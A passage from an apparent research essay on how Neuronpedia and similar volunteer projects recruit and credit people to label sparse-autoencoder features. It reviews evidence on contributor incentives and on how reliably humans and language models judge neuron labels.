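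How much contributors value this credit is unknown. A leaderboard shows the most active players to everyone, but only people who open a feature's page see the username beside its label, and many pages may have no readers. Contributors probably value credit more when they label features that other researchers are already studying.

A stronger incentive may be that the tools help people with their own research, as Bloom's use of lists suggests. A list first helps the person who makes it, who would have had to choose and organise the features for a paper anyway. Lists therefore depend less on goodwill than votes, which mostly help other people. This is an inference from how the tools work, since nobody has published a survey of why people use them.

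The same reasoning suggests that researchers are likely to correct misleading labels on important features, especially if readers of their papers will see the features' pages. A wrong label on a feature that nobody is studying may remain indefinitely.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* also sought contributions from people who had no paper to write. It suggested that newcomers explore GPT-2's features, make lists and leave comments, because "SAE researchers love nothing more than to find new insights on their SAEs". The reward was attention from the researcher who had trained the SAE. This could matter a good deal to a student hoping to enter the field, but only if the researcher read the comment and replied.

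### What Neuronpedia asks for now

Neuronpedia still asks for help, but its recent appeals are for other kinds of work. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists 13 posts from March 2025 to November 2026. Several headlines mention contributions or community projects, but none mentions writing labels by hand or voting on them.

The nearest equivalent to the old game is the Interpretability Explorer, a crowdsourced map of tools, papers and replications. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) opened it to the public in April 2026 with the post *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Anyone can add an item by hovering over a topic and clicking a button. A submission takes little time, as a label did, but it can also bring readers to the contributor's own work. The post includes "Community Contributors" in its byline and describes four outside projects, naming their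 authors.

Two of those authors explained what brought them to interpretability. Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, had applied a method from systems biology to diagrams of a model's reasoning. Zach Goldfine was taking a course in interpretability and built a tool for replicating published papers. Both asked readers to try what they had made, and Goldfine also asked for feedback and new replications. Lin and colleagues gave each of them a section of the newsletter, which is much more visible than a username beside a label.

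Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, marked several "opportunities to contribute" that did not necessarily require much experience. They wanted reliable benchmarks, newly trained models, improvements to the training method and a formal write-up of one surprising result. They also asked people not to paste the task into an AI system and submit its output.

A natural language autoencoder uses one model to translate an AI model's internal activity into ordinary text and another to try to reconstruct the activity from that text. When Lin and Chanin gave the first model the direction of an SAE feature instead, it sometimes produced a reasonable label, although they didn't know why. They also tried to score existing labels with the same pair of models. Converting a label into a direction and comparing it with the feature's direction worked poorly. Comparing the label's meaning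 with that of the first model's text worked somewhat better, but they called their best version "extremely hacky".

In 2023, players did both of these jobs, writing labels in one mode and checking them in the other. By May 2026, the platform was looking for people to study and improve the models that do this work. One volunteer, Francesco Zaffino, was already preparing a notebook to improve the new labels and compare them with those on Neuronpedia. Such work could improve the catalogue more than correcting labels one at a time, because a better method can improve thousands at once. But it requires programming skills, while the game was open to people with no technical knowledge.

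Neuronpedia followed the same pattern in a July 2026 post. It asked for more versions of the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts are represented inside a model and must be fitted to each model separately. It also thanked four people by username for improving SAELens, a library for working with SAEs. Code is in some ways easier to credit than labels, because a public record shows who changed what, and programmers can point to it when applying for jobs.

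The Neuronpedia guide also suggests that "community" now refers mainly to researchers. It says the 8.6 million neurons recently added to the site have "explanations from community researchers". This supports the view that outside research groups supplied most of the 1.3 million "community explanations" in bulk, though people may have written some by hand.

### Who gets paid

Some people connected with the platform receive money, but not for labelling. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) advertised a full-time fellowship with Neel Nanda through MATS, a research training programme. It offered a stipend and help with costs such as housing, food and transport. Applicants did not need research experience, so the fellowship could have appealed to newcomers who might otherwise have labelled features. The notice did not say that contributions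 to Neuronpedia would count in an application, so a volunteer who expected a record of careful labels to help would be guessing.

Neuronpedia's grants have paid for its running costs and Lin's work. In early 2024, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the platform for a year. The budget on Manifund included $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and the rest for Lin's living costs, with no line for annotators. According to Neuronpedia's terms, last updated in January 2025, the site has no plans to make money, so it has no income from the labels to share with the people who write them.

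If Lin had spent the whole contractor allowance, $36,000 a year, on annotators earning $15 an hour and writing one label a minute, they would have produced 144,000 labels. That would have covered about half of the features that Bloom's SAEs had just added. A minute is also very little time for a difficult feature, and no money would have been left in the budget for checking the labels.

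## What motivates contributors in other volunteer projects

Neuronpedia has not published how many people wrote its labels or how often they came back. Larger volunteer projects have kept such records, and researchers have run experiments on Wikipedia by giving awards to randomly chosen editors. The closest equivalent to Neuronpedia's problem is in biology. Since the 1990s, the staff of gene databases have had more genes to describe than they could manage, and have asked other scientists to help.

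### A few volunteers do most of the work

Zooniverse is a website where volunteers help scientists with tasks such as classifying galaxies and transcribing old ships' logbooks. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) analysed daily records from the first 180 days of seven projects that started on the site in 2010. The projects attracted 100,386 participants, who gave 129,540 hours of unpaid work. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for an American undergraduate research assistant, their time was worth about $1.55 million.

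Volunteers contributed very unequally. The most active 10% of a project's volunteers made 79% of its classifications on average, and at least 71% in every project. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person does almost everything, averaged 0.85. About 73% of participants never returned after their first day, and together they made only 15% of the classifications. The top contributors worked slightly faster than the rest, apparently because they had practised, but they contributed more mainly because they spent more hours. Even they visited less often over time, so the projects depended on publicity and new recruits.

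If Neuronpedia's labelling game followed the same pattern, a few enthusiasts wrote most of its 10,000 labels. With 500 players, for example, the 50 most active would have written about 7,900 labels, an average of 158 each, and the other 450 would have averaged fewer than five. A habit shared by those 50 people, such as a preference for short labels, would have affected most of the collection.

This inequality probably carries over to feature labels, because it appears in all seven Zooniverse projects, in open-source software and, even more strongly, on Wikipedia. The crowd would probably be smaller, because far fewer amateurs study sparse autoencoders than astronomy. In an article from Georgia Tech, Sauermann warned that people asked to help with science that seems boring "may just prefer to watch television". Even a crowd as large as Zooniverse's could not label every feature. At a label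 a minute, 129,540 hours would produce 7.8 million labels, enough for about one in eight of the features on Neuronpedia in March 2025.

Organisers can also choose how much to ask of each volunteer. *Storm Crowds* (Barbosu and Gans, 2017) studied a Zooniverse project that combined two tasks volunteers could previously do separately. After the change, each volunteer made fewer contributions on average, but anonymous volunteers made more complete, high-quality ones, and registered volunteers made as many complete ones as before. Neuronpedia could similarly ask for a label and a live test together, which would probably bring in fewer labels but more with evidence. The result for anonymous volunteers is also a reason to let people contribute without an account. Another reason is that the labelling game lost at least one player at its login screen.

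### Random awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors sometimes thank each other with a "barnstar", an award that they post on the recipient's page. For *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) picked 200 editors who were among the most productive 1% and had never received a barnstar. They gave barnstars to a random 100 of them and tracked all 200 for 90 days.

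For each editor, Restivo and van de Rijt divided article edits after the award by those in the 30 days before it. The median was 2.94 for recipients and 2.21 for the others, a difference of 33%, although they call it a 60% increase. An editor who kept the same pace for 90 days would score 3, so the typical recipient barely slowed down, while the typical editor without an award slowed by about a quarter. The barnstar seems to have prevented a decline more than it produced extra effort. Of the 19 editors who stopped editing, 14 had not received an award.

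Other editors later gave further barnstars to twelve of the recipients, compared with two people in the control group, although those twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients. If votes on feature labels similarly depended on contributors' reputations, they would be weaker evidence of the labels' quality.

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested awards on newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for eleven months, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, then randomly chose 150 of the remaining newcomers to receive a picture of an edelweiss on their talk page and a mention on a public list of winners. The final sample had 1,617 recipients and a control group of 2,390. In the following month, 42% of recipients made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the control group. For edits to articles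 alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. Recipients were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

These awards had no cash value, and most recipients used pseudonyms, so they could not expect much benefit to their careers. An award also doesn't depend on the task having an agreed answer or being one that only people can do. The effect on retention could therefore carry over to people who label features, even though language models label them cheaply. But a gain of seven percentage points means that a site with 100 new labellers a month would keep only about seven more of them if it gave them all awards.

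A small platform would also struggle to copy the award's prestige. Respected Wikipedians backed it, and winners read in their message that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month. Neuronpedia's best substitute might be a thank-you from the researcher who trained the SAE. This would be hard to test, because an experiment would need about 750 newcomers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Gallus found.

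Neither experiment measured the quality of the recipients' edits. This omission matters less for Wikipedia, where other editors often remove bad contributions quickly, than for a feature page that nobody else might visit.

### Badges on Stack Overflow

A badge differs from these awards because people know in advance what they must do to earn it. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) studied two badges on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One required casting 300 votes on questions or answers, and the other 600 votes on questions.

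They began with a mathematical model of a user who has a preferred mix of activities, p, including time spent away from the site. At each step, the user chooses an actual mix, x, to maximise

value of badges already earned + θ × expected future value − ‖x − p‖²

where θ is the probability of staying on the site for another step. The last term is the cost of doing things the user would rather not do. Far from the badge, the reward is remote and the user might leave before earning it, so x stays near p. As the badge gets closer, the user shifts towards the activity that earns it. Once the user has the badge, there is nothing left to gain from the extra effort, and x returns to p.

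The records from 2008 to 2010 showed a similar pattern. Voting rose in the weeks before people earned a badge, then fell almost immediately to near its earlier level. Before the 600-vote badge, people also voted less on answers, which suggests that they moved some of their effort to questions.

But this was not an experiment, and part of the rise may be an artifact of the analysis. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, point out that researchers align everyone's records on the day they earned the badge, and a person has to vote that day to earn it. Someone who votes on a random one in five days has a 20% chance of voting on an ordinary day but a 100% chance on the badge day. Averaging many such records produces a peak even if nobody cares about the badge.

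Hoernle and colleagues used a model that allowed for this. They fitted it to data on 6,916 people who earned the 600-vote badge between 2017 and 2019. More than 40% showed no response to the badge. About 20% voted much more as they approached it, and most of those almost stopped voting after earning it. In a separate survey of 70 active users, 24% chose badges as one of their motives.

Votes on questions are a good comparison for votes on feature labels, because Stack Overflow gives no reputation points for casting them. A badge would probably attract some extra votes on Neuronpedia too, but mainly from a minority and only for a while. The 20% is a share of people who had already cast 600 votes, and casual visitors could respond quite differently. A target number of votes would also encourage people to choose easy features.

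### Games that could score a player at once

In the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish launched in 2003, two strangers saw the same picture and tried to type the same word without communicating. When their words matched, both players scored points and the word became a label for the picture. The game banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on for that picture, so later pairs had to find less obvious ones. The game needed no answer key, because two strangers are unlikely to both type "dog" unless there is a dog in the picture.

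A version for features would avoid the cost of automatic scoring, but it would also favour vague labels. Shown the coloured cats, two players would both type "cat". If the game banned "cat", they might match on "pet", which is even vaguer. They would be unlikely to both type "cat with a color before it", and if the game accepted different wordings, something would have to judge whether they meant the same. The players could also agree and both be wrong, because top activations are only a sample of what a feature responds to, whereas a picture contains everything its label has to describe. Two people who saw only the passages about buffers would have no reason to guess that the feature also responds to Buffy.

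Foldit players instead compete on a physical measure, the program's estimate of the energy of each protein shape they fold on screen. Lower energy is better because proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. Sauermann and Franzoni cite Foldit as a case where volunteers made an important discovery, the structure of an enzyme in the same family as one that HIV needs. Players can work in teams and build on each other's partial solutions. Here too, a very small number of players made most of the improvements in score.

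A labelling game could use a feature's activation the way Foldit uses its energy estimate. If one player claims that the cat feature activates only when the text mentions a colour, an opponent can enter "the cat sat down" and check the activation immediately, with little compute. Lin's game also gave instant scores, but they depended on a language model's guesses. Foldit is therefore a better guide than the ESP Game, at least for claims about what activates a feature. But language models could write the test sentences, so it isn't clear that such a game would need human players.

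### Why open appeals to biologists mostly failed

*Announcing Neuronpedia* compared the platform to the shared databases of modern biology, and noted that internet platforms had helped researchers around the world study the human genome. Those databases contain gene annotations, which describe what each gene does and are usually based on published experiments. Like features, genes are numerous, and only a few people know much about any particular one.

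Attempts to find volunteer annotators have a poor record. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (Karp, 2016) reviews about 20 years of them. The Genome Sequence Database built a tool for outside contributions but received few, which was one reason it closed. Yeast researchers encouraged the staff of their database to build a similar tool, but used it so little that the staff withdrew it. Karp's group thought that checking an entry would take less time than writing one, so it asked scientists to review what its staff had written about their papers. Too few replied to make it worth continuing.

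EcoliWiki, which covered the bacterium *E. coli*, had a persuasive director who promoted it at many conferences. It averaged 46 contributors and 583 updates a year between 2007 and 2010, and ten contributors and 76 updates a year between 2013 and 2015.

Gene Wiki did much better. In *A Gene Wiki for Community Annotation of Gene Function*, Huss, Orozco and colleagues (2008) wanted to draw on a "Long Tail" of people who each contributed a little, whereas other databases relied on a few experts. The project put automatically generated pages about genes on Wikipedia for anyone to extend. By Karp's figures, 6,830 editors had written 1.42 million words for more than 10,000 genes, or about 208 words each. The figures don't show how many of the editors were scientists. *The Transcription Factor Encyclopedia*, however, reported that most entries in Gene Wiki and two similar projects still seemed to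 consist mainly of automated content.

Karp argued that Gene Wiki's success would not transfer to structured databases, because software could not analyse its free text. This objection is weaker now that language models can read free text, and Neuronpedia's labels are free text anyway. Participation is still a problem. If biologists seldom volunteered to describe genes they studied for a living, a general appeal to label features is unlikely to do better, especially when the pages already have automated labels.

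### Why databases kept paid curators

Besides low participation, databases had other reasons to keep paying professional curators. Curators learn a database's naming rules, its complicated software and the fixed list of terms (its controlled vocabulary) that makes entries comparable. Karp reported that some biologists with PhDs never became good at the job, even after long training. Curators also notice errors in published papers that the papers' authors would probably repeat. Asking authors to do the work may not save money, since they are usually paid scientists too and would have to learn the rules of several databases.

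Karp had a stake in this argument, because the US National Institutes of Health had recently cut the grants for two databases his group ran. But the failed projects he described belonged to several groups, and other databases also reported low participation.

Paid curators could not keep up either. At WormBase, a database for a roundworm that geneticists often study, they handled about 120 papers a year for each type of data, while the literature grew by about 250, according to *WormBase 2017*. *WikiGenomes* (Putman, Lelong and colleagues, 2017) noted that there was no money for full curation of the thousands of newly sequenced organisms. Neuronpedia has far more entries relative to its staff, and has used language models to make up the shortfall. It has no agreed vocabulary for features, so volunteers have fewer rules to learn, but two people can describe the same thing differently without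 realising it.

### Asking the right person at the right time

Databases had more success when they wrote to researchers who had just published a paper and asked for help with that paper. PomBase, a database for fission yeast, took this approach furthest. *Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes how PomBase staff email the author by name, usually within days of the paper appearing in a public index. The author records the results in a step-by-step form, and a professional curator checks them. By February 2019, authors had added 13,982 annotations from 789 papers.

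WormBase tried to reduce authors' work by having software read each paper and fill in much of the form. *Text mining meets community curation* reports that after five months, 15.4% of authors were taking part, about the same as under the old system. *WormBase in 2022* reports that the rate later rose, so the easier form may have helped eventually.

| Database | Request | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
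| EcoliWiki | Any *E. coli* scientist: add information | 10 people a year, 2013–2015 | Karp |
| FlyBase (fruit flies) | Authors: list a paper's genes and types of data | 44% over nine months | Karp |
| WormBase, by 2017 | Authors: record the traits of altered worms | 16% (362 of 2,282 papers) | *WormBase 2017* |
| WormBase, 2021 | Authors: check a partly completed form | About 26%, up from 21% | *WormBase in 2022* |
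| PomBase | Authors: annotate the whole paper in detail | 18% in 2013, 50% by 2019 | Lock and colleagues |

PomBase asked for the most work and got the highest response. One explanation is that fission yeast researchers rely on it. In a 2013 survey, 81% of respondents said they used the database daily or weekly. There are only about 2,000 fission yeast researchers, so a small pool of experts may not be a problem if they need the resource and know the people who run it. *BioGPS*, which describes another gene website, similarly argues that community projects depend on a feedback loop involving scientific usefulness and use by the community.

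Timing and persistence probably helped too. At FlyBase, the response rate was 44% for newer papers and 35% when staff waited two to 13 months after publication. Some PomBase authors took part only after four or five reminders. But Lock and colleagues acknowledge that they made many changes at once, without a control group, so they can't say which ones raised the response rate from 18% to 50%.

Lock and colleagues found authors as accurate as professional curators but less thorough. Curators corrected authors' mistakes about the database's rules, and authors noticed when a curator had linked a result to the wrong mutant. Lock and colleagues offer this exchange as an answer to Karp's worry about cost, since it produced better entries than either group would have produced alone.

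This approach could work for only a small share of feature labels. A researcher who has published experiments on ten particular features is much more like a gene paper's author than a researcher who has trained an SAE, because training produces thousands of features that the researcher has never looked at. Neuronpedia could write to researchers soon after they publish such experiments, show them the existing labels and ask for corrections. If 200 papers a year each examined ten features, and authors responded at rates between WormBase's 16% and PomBase's 50%, the site would gain between 320 and 1,000 checked features a year.

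That would be a tiny part of the catalogue, but it would include features that other researchers are likely to look up. Since automated labels cost so little, the request makes sense only when the author knows something a language model would miss, such as what happened when the author steered the model with the feature.

Gene databases are moving towards a similar division of labour. In the system that *WormBase 2024* describes, software identifies the genes and types of data in a new paper, and the paper's authors confirm or correct what the software found. They can also add details of their experiments.

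### Credit that scientists can use

A single annotation is too small to publish, so some projects have looked for ways to combine many into recognised academic work. In *The Zebrafish GenomeWiki*, volunteers first learned the annotation rules from a curator. The project recorded what each volunteer contributed and made the contributors authors of the paper about it. A single feature label is also too small to publish, but 500 checked labels could form a dataset with named authors.

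The journal *PLOS Computational Biology* gives scientists credit for longer contributions to Wikipedia. They write a "Topic Page", which is published both as a citable, peer-reviewed article and as a Wikipedia entry. In *Submit a Topic Page to PLOS Computational Biology and Wikipedia*, Christophe Dessimoz reports that two pages from his lab received 27,400 and 4,400 views in 2017. Ordinary work on Wikipedia brings less professional benefit. *Wikipedia: Why is the common knowledge resource still neglected by academics?* (2019) reports that universities did not routinely value it in tenure decisions.

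PomBase displays its contributors' names and records their ORCIDs, which are permanent IDs for researchers. Seven heads of research groups told PomBase staff that they had mentioned their annotations in grant proposals as evidence that they share their data, and 22 more planned to. Neuronpedia could easily adopt ORCIDs, which would be more useful on a CV than a username.

None of these projects tested credit by offering it to only some contributors, so its effect on participation is unknown. Credit would probably matter most to students and researchers, who can use it in applications. Hobbyists have less use for a citation, but the edelweiss awards, which didn't include one, kept more newcomers on Wikipedia.

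## Experiments in which people write or judge feature labels

Attracting contributors helps only if their judgements are reliable. Researchers cannot measure that reliability from Neuronpedia's records, because visitors choose different features and few pages have opinions from several people. In controlled experiments, researchers choose the features, give several people the same evidence and compare their answers. Participants have usually been paid crowd workers or other researchers, and much of this research is on image models, whose neurons respond to parts of pictures instead of words.

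### Sixty thousand descriptions of image neurons

For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to describe about 20,000 neurons from seven image models. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated a neuron most, with the responsive regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Workers needed a good record on the site and had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for each of two neurons. Each description took around 30 seconds and earned $0.08, or about $9.60 an hour. Three people described each neuron, which produced about 60,000 descriptions, known as MILANNOTATIONS. They cost about $4,800 before fees.

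The three workers often gave different answers. For one neuron, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second label covers much of what the other two mention, so the workers may have seen the same pattern and described it more or less generally. For another neuron, they wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which differ only in detail.

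Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across image models. These scores are low, but BERTScore doesn't separate labels that contradict each other from labels that differ only in how specific they are, so the scores cannot be used to count the neurons with contested labels.

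The descriptions served as training data for a model that labels neurons automatically. On four networks that the model had not seen in training, its labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the workers' labels, higher than the workers' labels scored against each other. This doesn't mean that the model was more accurate, because its labels averaged only about three words, and a short, typical phrase can be fairly close to three different answers at once.

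Crowd workers can also overlook a class of patterns. In Sparse Feature Circuits, a 2024 project on how features combine to produce a language model's behaviour, crowd workers who described features tended to name topics and miss grammar, which was central to the project. One group of features, for example, detected whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural and promoted the matching verb form. When the researchers labelled features themselves, their most common label was "plural nouns", which McCann later counted on 101 of 722 features.

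The project's researchers also tested their own judgements on a practical task. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then inspected the 67 features behind its decisions and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies balanced by gender, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Choosing 55 features with the help of the correct gender labels gave the same accuracy. A test like this can expose mistakes that all the annotators share, which measuring agreement cannot.

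### Agreement beyond chance

When annotators choose from a fixed set of answers, researchers can count how often they agree. But some agreement is due to chance. If two people each approve 90% of labels at random, they will give the same verdict on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

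Suppose that two annotators each judge 40 labels. One approves 27, the other approves 28, and they give the same verdict on 37, so pₒ is 0.925. By chance, both would approve a label with probability 27/40 × 28/40, or 0.4725, and both would reject it with probability 13/40 × 12/40, or 0.0975. Their sum, pₑ, is 0.57, so kappa is 0.355 / 0.43, or about 0.83.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders reviewed its explanations of 40 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Neither saw the agent's scores or the other's answers. They rated how plausible each explanation was from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. They gave the same pass or fail verdict on 92.5% of the explanations,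 with a kappa of 0.826.

They agreed less about how a feature's input and output meanings relate. They had three options:

- **Equivalent:** both express the same concept. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- **Shift:** the concepts differ but have a clear connection. Another responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
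- **Break:** the evidence shows no connection. A third responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The researchers chose the same option for 70% of the features, and kappa was 0.576.

Together, these two figures imply a chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who use three options in the same proportions have a chance agreement of at least 33%, so the two researchers must have used them in different proportions. They disagreed on only 12 features, and the figures are possible only if at least 11 of those disagreements followed one pattern, with one researcher always choosing the same option and the other always choosing the same alternative. The researchers therefore probably disagreed because they drew the line between two options differently, not because they were careless. A third annotator could break the ties, but a clearer definition would be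 more useful.

Liu and colleagues classified 215 features with help from a language model, and one of their main findings is that 70.7% were Shift or Break. Disagreement between the two researchers over whether a feature was Shift or Break would not affect this total, but disagreement over whether it was Equivalent or Shift could change it considerably.

Even the higher kappa does not show that the explanations are true, because two experts can agree that a false explanation is plausible, especially when both rely on the same evidence.

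### Why top activations mislead raters

In many crowd studies, raters see a neuron's top activations beside a label and say how well the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, argue that this method gives unreliable results. The method tests only recall, so every rater could approve "the word 'cat'" for the cat feature. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would all see the same one-sided sample.

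Their alternative is to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole set of images. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. They didn't need to know anything about neurons, because the researchers already had the activations and made the comparison themselves. The task took about 15 seconds and paid $0.05, or roughly $12 an hour. The workers were in the United States, with more than 10,000 approved tasks each and an approval rate above 98%.

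Having three people check all 50,000 images in the dataset for one label would cost about $600. The researchers reduced the cost by choosing the images more carefully and getting more information from each rating.

### Choosing which images to show

A small random sample is no use for a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, 180 random images will probably contain none, and the ratings will reveal nothing about the label "lizard". The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation, so the ideal probability of choosing image x is

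q(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and c(x) is the presence of the concept, each measured relative to its average. Researchers know a(x), but c(x) is what they are paying the workers to find out. They therefore estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They also mix in some random choice, with a weight of 20%, so that no image is ruled out.

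This sample contains far too many lizards, so the calculation has to correct for the excess. An image that was 50 times as likely to appear in this sample as in a random one counts for one-fiftieth as much. With this correction, the method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, the average error fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could hardly detect, the error was 27% with either method. Human judgement would also add most on the concepts that a model fails to recognise.

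A simpler version doesn't need a second model. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose images according to the square of the neuron's activation. This was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling. A site like Neuronpedia could do the same with text, provided it showed raters some passages that activate the feature weakly or not at all, along with those that activate it strongly.

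### Combining unreliable ratings

To measure workers' error rate, the researchers chose ten neurons with fairly clear concepts and had nine people rate each of 600 images per neuron. Judged against the dataset's own labels, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. The 2025 paper had found an error rate of 13%, using five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". How often workers make mistakes therefore seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to judge.

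Errors matter most when the concept is rare. A worker with a 23% error rate who checked all 50,000 images for the 50 lizards would find about 38 of them and wrongly select about 11,500 other images, so only about one selection in 300 would be correct.

The researchers' solution is to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given all the ratings R:

P(concept | R) = P(R | concept) P(concept) / [P(R | concept) P(concept) + P(R | no concept) P(no concept)]

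P(concept) is the probability that an image shows the concept, before anyone has rated it. Suppose it is 5%, and each rater independently has a 23% chance of being wrong. If two of three raters select the image, the probability rises to only 15%. If all three select it, the probability rises to 66%. A majority vote would treat both results as a definite yes. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate for a lizard is 50%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 77%.

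This method reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together with the better choice of images, it let Oikarinen and colleagues test 1,000 labels, with 180 images per label and three raters per image, for $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. At that price, the estimated correlation for a single label was still off by around 20% on average. That is accurate enough to compare methods across 100 neurons, but not to choose between two labels with similar scores for one neuron.

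The workers' agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was 0.395 for the ten test neurons. In the main study, it was 0.274 for one image model and 0.191 for the other. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test neurons themselves, they reached 0.774. Some of the workers' disagreement came from the labels. An automated method had produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a worker could look for in an image.

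### How the labelling methods ranked

The main study compared five automated methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Its scores are correlations, so a perfect label would score 1.

| Method | How it finds a label | Score using SigLIP's estimates | Score by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits the whole range of activations | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses a model that matches images with text | 0.15 | 0.10 |
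| INVERT | Searches the dataset's class names | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | Has a language model run experiments | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the top images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first under every way of combining the ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to explain all of a neuron's activations. But the version they tested could also have had an advantage because it learned its labels from SigLIP, which then supplied the starting probabilities for scoring those labels. When they gave every image the same starting probability, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant for either image model.

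The researchers also ran a practical test, using each method's labels to find neurons that could recognise classes of images from other datasets. Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, though on one it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. They focused on the top images, which often made their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varied more. But they used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. The researchers also expect such methods to do better on SAE features, because those features are less polysemantic.

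The choice of raters may also have affected the ranking. The researchers warn that crowd workers may favour simple labels over complex ones that require specialist knowledge, and recommend expert raters for specialised subjects. Text features would often require expert raters. Liu and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", which combine a preposition with an article. Their agent's label for it passed its tests perfectly, but a rater who knew no Italian could not have applied the label and might have preferred a vaguer one.

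Low scores can also occur because a neuron is polysemantic, such as one that responded to both trains and invertebrates. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object more generally that a score based on a written label mixes up the quality of the label with the clarity of the feature. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) avoids this problem by using no labels. In the task it builds on, people see images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images belongs with the strong ones. If people do well on a feature, it must have a recognisable pattern, even if nobody has described it correctly yet.

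### Language models as judges

A platform may not need volunteers to judge labels if a machine can do it as well as people. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label. They recommend relying on the machine when fewer than 100 ratings can be collected, combining machine and human judgements for 100 to 1,000, and using people alone for more than 1,000. A public feature page would rarely attract 100 votes. However, the comparison used only ten neurons, and their fairly clear visual concepts suited SigLIP well.

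Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for text features in *C2R*, where they tested a new way of training SAEs. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-5-mini could replace human judges. They recruited three annotators from a university, all with high-school-level English, and paid them the standard campus rate for research participants.

Each annotator labeled 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they read passages with the activating words highlighted, wrote a label of no more than 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, GPT-5-mini's predictions matched 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions. If a third of the passages activated the feature, this would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94, so chance cannot explain the agreement.

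But the annotators made their predictions from their own labels, so they could make the same predictions from different labels. The two cat labels would select the same passages unless the test included a near miss. In one of the paper's examples, the label describes words for round shapes, and one of the 15 test passages is a near miss that mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. Most of the other passages have nothing to do with roundness in any sense.

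Jin and colleagues also scored each feature by the share of correct predictions and compared the scores from human and machine judgements. The correlations for the three annotators were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, averaging 0.74. These correlations are less impressive than the 97.3%, probably because most features were easy. In the paper's main evaluation, scores averaged about 0.92 for most types of SAE, or roughly one mistake in 15 passages, so one or two extra mistakes could change a feature's rank considerably. GPT-5-mini looks like a good substitute for these annotators when researchers want an average over many features, but less reliable for telling which of two features has the clearer meaning.

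In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used a harder task, two experts and a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave pass or fail verdicts on the agent's explanations of 40 features. The model agreed with one expert on 38 features and with the other on 37, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (37).

### People and machines as label writers

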